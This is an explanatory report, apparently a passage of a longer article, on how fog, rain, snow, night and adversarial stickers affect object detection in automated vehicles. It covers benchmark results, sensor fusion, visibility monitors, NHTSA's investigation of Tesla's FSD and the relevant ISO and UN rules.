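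The researchers report that a significant portion of the scenarios went well. They chose the cases they describe in detail to illustrate failures, so those cases don't show how often failures occur. CARLA's weather is also simplified, and its cameras lack the motion blur that real cameras produce when moving fast.

### Two drives in a real car

To check the simulations, the researchers had a human driver take a test car towards a real stop sign twice, with a person standing partly in front of the sign. The mean confidence passed 0.75 at about 28 m from the sign and stayed high until about 12 m. It then fell from 0.85 to 0.15 at around 10 m and recovered at 7 m, barely in time for a car travelling at 10 mph, which needs 5.84 m to stop.

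At 25 mph the car needs 19.8 m to stop. Confidence stayed near zero until the car was that close to the sign, and passed 0.75 only just before 13 m. All five detectors initially missed the sign, so the standard deviation was also almost zero, and an alarm based on their disagreement would not have gone off.

The detectors found the sign at 28 m in one drive and at 13 m in the other. The difference could be due to speed, the person's exact position or chance, and two drives aren't enough to tell which. They do confirm that late recognition and sudden losses of confidence also happen outside the simulator.

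### Real photographs of fog, rain, snow and night

Far more real images exist of vehicles and pedestrians than of stop signs at measured distances. In *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?*, Mahin, Das and colleagues (2026) trained five detectors on 12,424 clear daytime images from BDD100K, a large American collection of driving footage. They then tested the detectors, without adaptation, on ACDC's Swiss photographs of fog, rain, snow and night scenes. The classes were car, bus, truck and person.

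The score is average precision. A box counts as correct if its label is right and its overlap with the true box is at least half of the total area the two boxes cover. Including boxes with lower confidence raises recall (the share of real objects found) and usually lowers precision (the share of boxes that are correct). Average precision is the precision averaged over all levels of recall. Mahin and colleagues average it over the four classes with equal weight. The table shows the score on clear BDD100K images and the percentage by which it falls on ACDC.

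| Detector | Clear score | Fog | Rain | Snow | Night |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv8n (small) | 0.602 | 0% | 29.4% | 23.5% | 57.5% |
| YOLOv8m | 0.670 | 0.2% | 24.6% | 23.3% | 52.8% |
| YOLO11m | 0.682 | 0% | 24.1% | 24.4% | 53.6% |
| Faster R-CNN | 0.559 | 0% | 19.2% | 16.1% | 50.4% |
| DETR | 0.280 | 3.0% | 35.4% | 24.4% | 62.9% |

Every detector did worst at night, which fits the NIST finding about a low sun. But the size of the drops depends heavily on two rare classes. The night photographs contain 2,000 cars and 829 people, but only 57 buses and 22 trucks. Buses and trucks make up under 3% of the objects but count for half of the score. Each of the three YOLO detectors found five of the 22 trucks, a recall of 22.73%, and finding one more would have raised that recall by 4.5 points.

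YOLO11m's score fell at night by 91% for trucks and 22% for cars. The headline result that detectors lose more than half their accuracy in the dark mostly reflects a few dozen large vehicles. Averaged over cars and people alone, the fall is 27% instead of 53.6% for YOLO11m, and 39% instead of 62.9% for DETR. These losses are still serious, and the one for people is more worrying because YOLO11m found only 36% of the pedestrians at night.

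DETR's drop, the largest of the five, is also weak evidence about transformers. Its score on clear images is half of Faster R-CNN's, so the training settings that all five models shared probably suited it badly. Faster R-CNN keeps the largest share of its clear-weather score, an average of 80% over the four conditions, compared with 75% for YOLO11m. But YOLO11m scores higher in those conditions, 0.51 against 0.45, and the score matters more than the share kept when choosing between the two for bad weather.

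The clear and bad-weather photographs also come from different countries and cameras. Scores for buses fell by 45% to 66% in snow while scores for cars hardly changed, but part of that drop may be because buses in Zurich look different from buses in New York. YOLO11m scored slightly higher on the foggy Swiss photographs than on the clear American ones, perhaps because the Swiss scenes were easier or the fog was thin.

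The YOLO detectors were surprisingly well calibrated, with a calibration error of about 0.02 or lower in all conditions. Faster R-CNN's error rose from 0.20 on clear images to between 0.24 and 0.28, and DETR's rose from 0.44 to between 0.53 and 0.58. But calibration error covers only the boxes a detector reports, so the well-calibrated YOLO11m can still miss most of the people on a dark street.

### The same scene in clear air and in fog

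Panwar, Varshney and Patil (2026), in *FogDrive*, point out that ACDC includes clear photographs to match its bad-weather ones. A test on those would have shown how much of each fall in performance comes from the move to Switzerland, but not how the falls depend on the density of the fog, which nobody recorded. To study the effect of density, *FogDrive* uses 666 scenes simulated in CARLA, half of them at night. Each scene comes in clear air and in three densities of fog, with everything else unchanged.

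Fog density is defined by visibility, the distance at which an object keeps 5% of its contrast, and the fog follows the exponential model described earlier. One YOLOv8m detector was trained on clear images and one on each fog density. The clear-trained detector was also tested on foggy images that had first been cleaned. The detectors were scored by average precision for vehicles, and the clear-trained one scored 0.692 in clear air.

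| Visibility | Trained on clear images | Same, with the best fog removal | Trained on this fog |
|---|---|---|---|
| 165 m | 0.561 | 0.627 | 0.693 |
| 100 m | 0.459 | 0.559 | 0.716 |
| 50 m | 0.272 | 0.438 | 0.647 |

Here the detector trained on clear images loses 19%, 34% and 61% of its score as the fog thickens. Only the fog changes, so it must be the cause. The finding by Mahin and colleagues that fog had almost no effect should therefore not reassure anyone about dense fog.

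Most of the loss comes from missed vehicles. In the densest fog, recall drops from 62% to 25%, while precision drops only from 81% to 69%. Some of the missed vehicles are invisible, because FogDrive labels vehicles up to 100 m away in every version of a scene. At a visibility of 50 m, contrast falls to 5% over each 50 m, so a vehicle at 100 m keeps only 0.25% of its contrast, which is less than one step on a scale of 256 brightness levels. Missing such a vehicle isn't a fault in the detector, but the car still has to drive as if one might be there.

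A detector trained on foggy images finds nearly everything the camera can still see, while removing the fog before detection recovers 40% to 50% of the performance lost to fog. The fog-removal method whose output was closest to the clear picture was not the best for detection. It did no better than a simple technique from 2009 that needs no training data, which is consistent with the earlier evidence on restoration.

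The score at 100 m visibility, 0.716, is higher than the score in clear air. Panwar and colleagues suggest that moderate fog hides distracting background but leaves the labelled vehicles visible. The difference is so small that it could also be due to chance.

The last column is a best case because, as in the CURE-TSR comparison, the same simulation produced the weather for training and testing. Each detector was also trained on the same fog density it was tested on, which a developer can't know in advance. A developer could instead train on a mix of densities, which usually worked at least as well as training on one density in separate tests with detectors that also used lidar. FogDrive doesn't label traffic signs, but they are much smaller than vehicles, so the same fog will probably impair their detection more.

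### Multimodal models that choose the cautious answer

Some driving systems now use multimodal models. *ObsDriveBench* (Yan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested such models with more than 13,000 multiple-choice questions about real drives in normal weather, rain, sleet, snow and fog. The models received a camera image together with lidar and radar measurements drawn as overhead maps.

The questions cover different steps between seeing and acting. Some are about whether a sensor can observe a given object fully, partly or not at all. Others are about which object or region is most dangerous, what the car should do when visibility is poor, or whether a proposed path is safe. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for some of the models. Alpamayo-1.5 is built for driving.

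| Model | How observable is the object? | Where is the risk? | What is the safe action? | Is this path safe? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 43.6 | 53.3 | 92.2 | 54.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 54.5 | 68.3 | 99.8 | 72.3 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 34.2 | 60.1 | 99.8 | 79.2 |
| Alpamayo-1.5 | 12.2 | 56.8 | 99.6 | 42.5 |

Yan and colleagues conclude that the models can detect that a scene calls for caution but can't identify the danger. However, a model that always picks the most cautious option would also score close to 100% in the third column. Alpamayo-1.5 fits this description rather well, since it chose the safe action 99.6% of the time but judged observability correctly only 12% of the time. Distinguishing between these explanations would require questions where the right answer is to drive on.

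The effect of weather is less clear than the paper suggests. Yan and colleagues report that most models judge observability best in normal weather, but GPT-5 was right 39.6% of the time in normal weather, 48.2% in snow and 53.6% in sleet, and Gemini did best in fog. Roads and traffic also differ between the weather conditions, so this comparison, like the one between BDD100K and ACDC, can't isolate the effect of weather.

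Gemini's high scores may also overstate its ability, because Yan and colleagues used Gemini 3.1 Pro, Qwen3-VL-32B and a third tested model to write and refine the labels and questions. People then checked the questions and corrected mistakes, but a model may still do better on questions that it helped to phrase.

Training a smaller model on questions of the same kind, with normal weather alone, raised its score for judging paths from 52% to 98%. This large a jump suggests that the model learned how the benchmark constructs its unsafe paths. Some of what it learned carried over to another driving benchmark. After further training on bad weather, it did better than the original on all 20 comparisons there, but only by 0.1 to 2.4 points.

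### Stickers on a stop sign

Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, put black and white stickers designed to look like graffiti on a real stop sign and filmed it from a moving car. Their classifier labeled the sign "speed limit 45" in 84.8% of the sampled frames, but classified the same kind of sign without stickers correctly in every frame. When they instead covered the whole sign with a printed poster whose changes were hard to notice, the attack succeeded in 100% of frames. The sticker attack also succeeded in 87.5% of frames against another classifier, trained mainly on German signs.

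A car could classify a sign by majority vote over several frames, but this helps only when most frames are classified correctly. If each frame independently had an 84.8% chance of being misclassified, a majority vote over five frames would be wrong 97% of the time.

The conditions favoured the attackers. They had built both classifiers, knew every weight, drove at no more than 20 mph, and tested on frames from only a few drives. They also cropped each frame to the sign by hand. With less careful cropping, the classifier that had misread the stop sign as a speed limit of 45 gave that answer in only about 70% of cases, though it still gave some wrong answer in about 90%. The 90% figure matters more for safety, because a car that mistakes a stop sign for a yield sign also fails to stop.

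A dispute in 2017 centred on cropping, because a car needs a detector and not just a classifier. Lu, Sibai and colleagues tested altered road signs on detectors, found that the attacks failed, and argued that there was no need to worry about such attacks on detectors in autonomous vehicles. Eykholt and colleagues first replied that their own experiments concerned classifiers, then reported that an improved version of their method fooled the YOLO detector without cropping. The earlier attacks had failed because they were too weak. Many published defences had likewise seemed to work until stronger attacks broke them.

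Neither side tested a production car. The original result shows that stickers can fool a classifier through real changes in distance and angle, which many people doubted at the time. It does not measure how likely a particular car on the road is to run a particular stop sign.

An attacker can succeed by delaying recognition of a stop sign, without causing a specific wrong label, as the NIST simulations with altered signs illustrate. Vassilev and colleagues changed the sign's contrast, texture and colour and kept the weather clear and bright. The five detectors' mean confidence was about 0.65 at 40 m, 0.15 at 31.55 m and 0.40 at the stopping distance. It settled above the threshold only at about 8 m. With a similarly altered sign in thick fog and under a low sun, confidence at the stopping distance was 0.02.

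## How vehicles on public roads deal with poor visibility

The tests described so far mostly scored what a network could recognise in camera images. A vehicle on the road can also track objects from frame to frame, measure distances with radar or lidar, look up the next junction on a map, and slow down when none of this is good enough. Its safety therefore doesn't have to depend on a single classifier being unaffected by weather. But these additional measures help only if they keep working in conditions where the cameras fail, and if the software detects a failure early enough to act on it.

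### Sensors that fail in different weather

A second camera helps when dirt or sun glare affects only the first, but fog affects both. Radar and lidar don't depend on daylight, because they send out their own signal and time its echo.

Car radar typically uses radio waves about 4 millimetres long. Fog droplets are roughly a hundredth of a millimetre across, so the waves pass them almost undisturbed. Lidar uses pulses of laser light whose wavelength is shorter than the droplets are wide, so fog scatters them much as it scatters visible light. In the simple fog model used earlier, with β = 0.02 per metre, an object 50 metres away keeps 37% of its contrast in a camera image. If fog weakens laser light equally, the lidar echo keeps only 14% of its strength (0.37²), because the pulse crosses the fog twice.

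| Sensor | Fog | Heavy rain | Snow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera | contrast falls with distance | drops on the lens, spray, reflections | flakes hide objects, and settled snow covers signs |
| Lidar | weaker echoes, plus false ones from nearby droplets | weaker echoes | false echoes from flakes |
| Radar | little effect | some loss and false echoes | little effect from dry flakes, but wet snow on the sensor can block it |

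Radar can detect a stopped lorry in fog too thick for any camera, but it measures direction coarsely and can't distinguish a stop sign from a speed limit sign.

The rule for combining the sensors matters as much as the sensors themselves. Suppose that in fog a camera misses 30% of stopped vehicles and a radar misses 10%, and that their errors are independent. If the car brakes when either sensor reports a vehicle, it misses 3%. If it brakes only when both agree, it misses 37%, which is worse than the camera alone. However, under the first rule the car also brakes for the false alarms of both sensors. The errors of a camera and a lidar are less likely to be independent, because the same fog weakens both.

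If a map records where the stop signs are, the car can start braking for a sign that is still hidden. This would have helped in the simulated approaches where an ambulance hid the sign until the car was about 12 metres away. The car still has to know its own position, and the map must be up to date. Even then, the map will not show other vehicles or a temporary sign that a road crew put up the same day.

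### Detecting that the cameras are no longer reliable

A visibility monitor estimates whether the sensors still work well enough, so that the system can slow the vehicle or alert the driver. The monitor is also a classifier, and it has to handle rare conditions.

The table compares two settings of a hypothetical monitor over 100,000 minutes of driving, assuming that visibility is actually too poor in one minute out of 1,000.

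| | Low threshold | High threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Poor minutes that it detects | 95 of 100 | 70 of 100 |
| Clear minutes with a false alarm | 999 (1%) | 50 (0.05%) |
| Share of alerts that are justified | 9% | 58% |

With the low threshold, about ten of every eleven alerts are false, and a driver will probably learn to ignore them. Most alerts are justified with the high threshold, but the monitor misses six times as many poor minutes. Raising the threshold to reduce false alarms therefore makes the monitor miss more poor minutes, even if no one has measured the increase.

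Delay also matters, because the time a monitor takes to detect a dust cloud and display an alert adds to the driver's reaction time.

### The investigation of Tesla's Full Self-Driving

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, steers, brakes and accelerates, but a human driver must watch the road and take over when necessary. Since October 2024, the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) has been investigating how FSD behaves when its cameras have poor visibility.

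According to NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), Tesla began moving from cameras and radar to cameras alone in mid-2021. It developed a visibility monitor, which NHTSA calls the degradation detection system, and sent it to cars as a software update. On 28 November 2023 a car using FSD was in a fatal crash. Jalopnik's *NHTSA Steps Up Investigation Into Tesla FSD In Low Visibility Conditions* reports that the car struck a pedestrian. Tesla reported the crash to NHTSA seven months later, on 27 June 2024, and began work on an improved monitor the next day. NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation that October based on four crashes.

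By March 2026 NHTSA had counted nine crashes, with one death and one injury. In the crashes it reviewed, the agency found that FSD failed to detect common conditions that impaired its cameras, or gave no alert until immediately before the impact. NHTSA also learned from Tesla's answers of further crashes in similar conditions, and in each one FSD had lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

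So the monitor and the object detection failed together, which is unsurprising if both use the same cameras. A second type of sensor could have provided a check. If a radar indicates a vehicle 60 metres ahead and the cameras show an empty road, the disagreement is a reason to slow down, even before it is clear which sensor is right.

The improved monitor may not have solved the problem. NHTSA reports that, according to Tesla's analysis, the update "may have affected" three of the nine crashes if the cars had had it. This is a weaker claim than saying it would have prevented them, and Tesla evidently expected no effect in the other six. The sample is also so small that, even if the nine were randomly selected from such crashes, the result would be compatible with a true share of affected crashes anywhere from about 7% to 70%.

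Based on these findings, the agency moved the case to an engineering analysis, EA26002, which will assess whether FSD can detect degraded visibility and alert the driver with enough time to respond (NHTSA, 2026). According to Electrek's *Tesla is one step away from having to recall FSD* (2026), the analysis covers an estimated 3,203,754 vehicles, up from about 2.4 million in the preliminary stage, and is the last step before the agency either closes a case or pushes for a recall.

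One limitation of the evidence from the nine crashes is the definition of reduced visibility in NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026). It covers only conditions that the vehicle cannot clear, such as glare, fog and airborne dust, and the agency notes that wipers and headlights may clear ordinary rain and darkness. The crashes are therefore weak evidence about night driving, where the detectors in the previous section lost the most accuracy.

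Nobody outside Tesla knows how far these cars drive in fog or glare, so nine crashes among 3.2 million vehicles could mean a low or a high risk in bad visibility. NHTSA has asked for monthly mileage in each driving mode, but not by visibility, so the figures would let it calculate crashes per mile of FSD use but not per mile in fog.

### Tesla's case for cameras alone

Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, has argued that radar made the combined signal noisier and that people drive with their eyes, Jalopnik reports. The first argument has some merit for the radars of 2021, because a low-resolution sensor picks up echoes from bridges and roadside metal, and software that treats these as obstacles will brake unnecessarily. But 快科技, citing Electrek, reports in *NHTSA施压特斯拉交出“雷达拯救我们”文件* (2026) that Musk conceded in a private message that high-resolution radar with cameras would be better than cameras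 alone, though he said no satisfactory radar existed. It adds that such radars are now widely available.

Human drivers show that driving by sight is possible, but not that it is safe in dense fog at normal speed. People are supposed to slow down when they can't see the road. A camera system that matched human vision would have to do the same, so it would still need a working monitor.

Tesla switched from using radar to cameras alone in 2021, which allows a rough comparison on real roads. If radar had been the main source of false alarms, unnecessary braking should have become rarer after the switch. *Tesla Phantom Braking Investigation Closed by Feds* summarises NHTSA's investigation of complaints about sudden slowdowns of 10 to 20 mph with nothing in front of the car. Complaints rose after the switch. But they also rose after Tesla announced a recall for phantom braking, also in 2021, and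 publicity alone can produce complaints, so this is weak evidence in favour of radar.

After software updates, complaints about needless braking in Teslas fell to 45 in 2024, 19 in 2025 and three in the first part of 2026, and the agency closed the case. A camera-only system can evidently learn to brake needlessly less often. The complaints don't show whether it also began to miss more real obstacles, because they cover only needless braking.

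Tesla also says it has removed the glare problem by "direct photon counting". It made the claim in an April 2025 earnings call, and by March 2026 NHTSA still had no information on when the update had reached cars or which ones had it. The name suggests that the network receives the camera sensor's raw light measurements instead of a processed picture. This could help in principle, because in fog that leaves 5% of the contrast, a 12-bit raw measurement still has about 205 levels between black and white, compared with about 13 in an ordinary picture. Raw measurements still contain the sensor's noise, though, and detail is lost wherever the sun has driven a pixel to its maximum.

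### What NHTSA asked for in July 2026

On 2 July 2026 the agency sent Tesla 24 numbered requests. Several would supply exactly the measurements that outsiders lack. NHTSA asked for:

- the greatest distance at which the system detects and classifies objects in clear air, fog, smoke and glare
- the time from when an obscured area comes into view to when the system recognises it, and from there to the alert and to disengagement
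- the monitor's counts of correct alarms, false alarms and misses, for the older version and for a newer one called Vision Failsafe Ranker
- the number of training and test examples that contain fog, glare or dust
- every change made since April 2023 to reduce false alarms and needless braking in poor visibility, with any effect on missed detections

NHTSA also asked about the alert. In 2024 Tesla changed its "FSD Degraded" warning from red to yellow and removed the chime. A quieter warning is a reasonable response to frequent false alarms, as the invented monitor shows, but drivers are more likely to miss a justified warning. The agency wrote that drivers in the nine crashes may not have known that FSD had reached its limits, or that they were responsible for intervening.

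Tesla's public statements may have contributed to this. The agency listed 15 examples, including a company post that "FSD Supervised can drive in whiteout conditions" and one by Musk that it "can operate in all conditions". It asked Tesla whether each statement was accurate and whether it implied more capability than the system has.

NHTSA's most publicized request concerns "Radar Saves Us", an internal document that Tesla had already handed over. NHTSA considers it particularly relevant to Tesla's understanding of the limits of a camera-only system, and wants the related messages, tests and safety assessments. The title is suggestive, but it doesn't show what the engineers found, in which conditions, or with what kind of radar.

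Tesla had until 12 August to respond or face penalties of up to $27,874 a day. On 5 August it asked for more time on eight of the 24 requests, and the agency agreed the next day. NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) moved the deadline for those eight to 23 September. They include the requests about the radar document, photon counting, data on individual crashes and the changes made to reduce false alarms. Answers about the detection distances, the redesigned alert and the monitor's error counts were still due in August.

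The answers due by these two deadlines may not become public. Tesla claimed confidentiality for all of an earlier response, so no public version exists, according to NHTSA's *Notice of Confidential Response to Follow Up Email of 7/1/2025* (2025). Land Line's *Tesla ‘self-driving’ feature under scrutiny as feds ramp up investigation* counted 55 documents on the investigation's page, nearly all either fully redacted or requests for redaction. After both dates had passed, Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* described the investigation as still under way.

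The crash that prompted the Digital Trends article illustrates how unreliable a human fallback can be. On 13 October 2026, a Tesla drove through cones and flares on a closed Californian motorway and hit a parked police car. The driver reportedly said he had been asleep with FSD engaged. Investigators had not confirmed that FSD was active, and nothing yet shows that poor visibility played a part. But if his account is right, a silent visibility alert would not have reached him.

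Stopping automatically is not always safe, because in fog the drivers behind may not see a car stopped in a traffic lane in time. *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes* (Popa, 2026) reports on two fatal US crashes in which Teslas with driver assistance engaged were stationary in live traffic lanes. Tesla redacted the reasons, so it is unclear whether the cameras played a role.

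### Driverless taxis in rain, fog and snow

A driverless taxi cannot hand over control, so its operator has to decide in advance where and when it may run. An automated vehicle's operational design domain is the set of roads, speeds, times of day and weather in which it is meant to operate. If conditions fall outside that domain during a trip, the vehicle has to reach a safe place to stop on its own.

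Waymo, the best-known robotaxi operator in the United States, combines cameras, lidar and radar. It began its service around Phoenix, where rain is rare, and has tested cars with people at the wheel in snowier places such as Michigan. It has also suspended rides during severe storms. This limits its cars' exposure to the hardest conditions while the company collects data on them. Tesla's supervised system leaves much of the decision whether to drive in such conditions to the driver.

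Waymo's crash record is less informative about bad weather than about driving in general. The comparisons with human drivers published up to 2025 come from cities such as Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin, which have some fog and hardly any snow. Even in a foggy city, the overall crash rate can obscure a high rate in fog. If 1% of the miles are in fog and the crash rate there is ten times as high as elsewhere, the overall rate rises by only 9%. Suspending rides in storms protects passengers and also lowers the overall rate, but it leaves no data on how the cars would have performed in those storms.

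To show from road driving alone, with 95% confidence, that a fleet has fewer than one serious crash per million miles in fog, an operator needs about three million miles in fog without a serious crash. If fog makes up 1% of the fleet's driving, that means 300 million miles in total, all with essentially the same software. Simulation and closed-track tests can provide some of the evidence, though the traffic-sign experiments cast doubt on simulated weather.

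Tesla also runs a driverless service. Its Cybercab, which normally has no steering wheel or pedals, began carrying paying passengers in Austin on 3 September 2026, according to UA.News' *Tesla asked to classify its response to NHTSA on Cybercab safety*, which relays a report by Electrek. A guide for emergency crews lists moderate rain, fog and snow among the vehicle's operating conditions, but nobody can test that claim without a numerical definition of "moderate". The *FogDrive* detector trained on clear images lost about three times as much of its score at a visibility of 50 metres as at 165 metres, and a person might call either fog moderate. Tesla gave NHTSA a separate account of how it certified the vehicle and asked the agency to keep all of it confidential.

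### What standards and rules require

The international standard ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers hazards that arise without a malfunction. For example, a camera facing a low sun may work as designed and still miss a pedestrian. The standard calls circumstances such as the low sun triggering conditions. Developers who follow it search for these conditions systematically, reduce the risk from those they find, and test the result. The standard also covers foreseeable misuse, which for a supervised system would include a driver who stops watching the road because the car has handled fog before.

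ISO 21448 sorts driving scenarios by whether they are known and whether they are hazardous. Work on known hazards resembles the training and testing on simulated weather described earlier. Developers are supposed to search for unknown hazards with varied road tests and unusual combinations of conditions, then argue that the remaining risk is acceptably low. ISO 21448 does not specify a fog density at which a car must still recognise a stop sign, and following the standard is voluntary unless a law or contract requires it.

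United Nations vehicle regulations are binding in the countries that apply them, which include European Union members but not the United States. Regulation 157 covers systems that keep a car in its lane and let the driver stop watching the road until the system signals them to take over. Such a system must have a strategy for weather that shortens its sensors' range, for example staying off, slowing down or returning control to the driver. After signalling the driver to take over, it must normally keep driving safely for at least ten seconds before it begins an emergency stop. At 72 km/h the car travels 200 metres in that time, so if it detects a fog bank only on entering it, it must either handle the fog for that distance or slow down at once.

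Regulation 171 covers driver-assistance systems, in which the driver remains responsible. Manufacturers must define the system's limits, and the system must alert the driver when it detects that it has reached one. If it fails to detect this, as in the US crashes, it gives no alert. Under the regulation, an authority examines the manufacturer's evidence before approving the system, whereas US manufacturers certify their own vehicles and the regulator investigates defects afterwards. Approval doesn't make the evidence public. Popa reports that the Dutch authority's file on Tesla's system is sealed.

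Under either scheme, people discover some hazards only after cars are in use, and the manufacturer must then be able to find the relevant crashes in its own data. Tesla told NHTSA that limits in its data and labelling had prevented it from consistently identifying crashes that happened with FSD engaged. The agency believes this could have led to under-reporting for part of the period it examined, so the count of nine may be too low.
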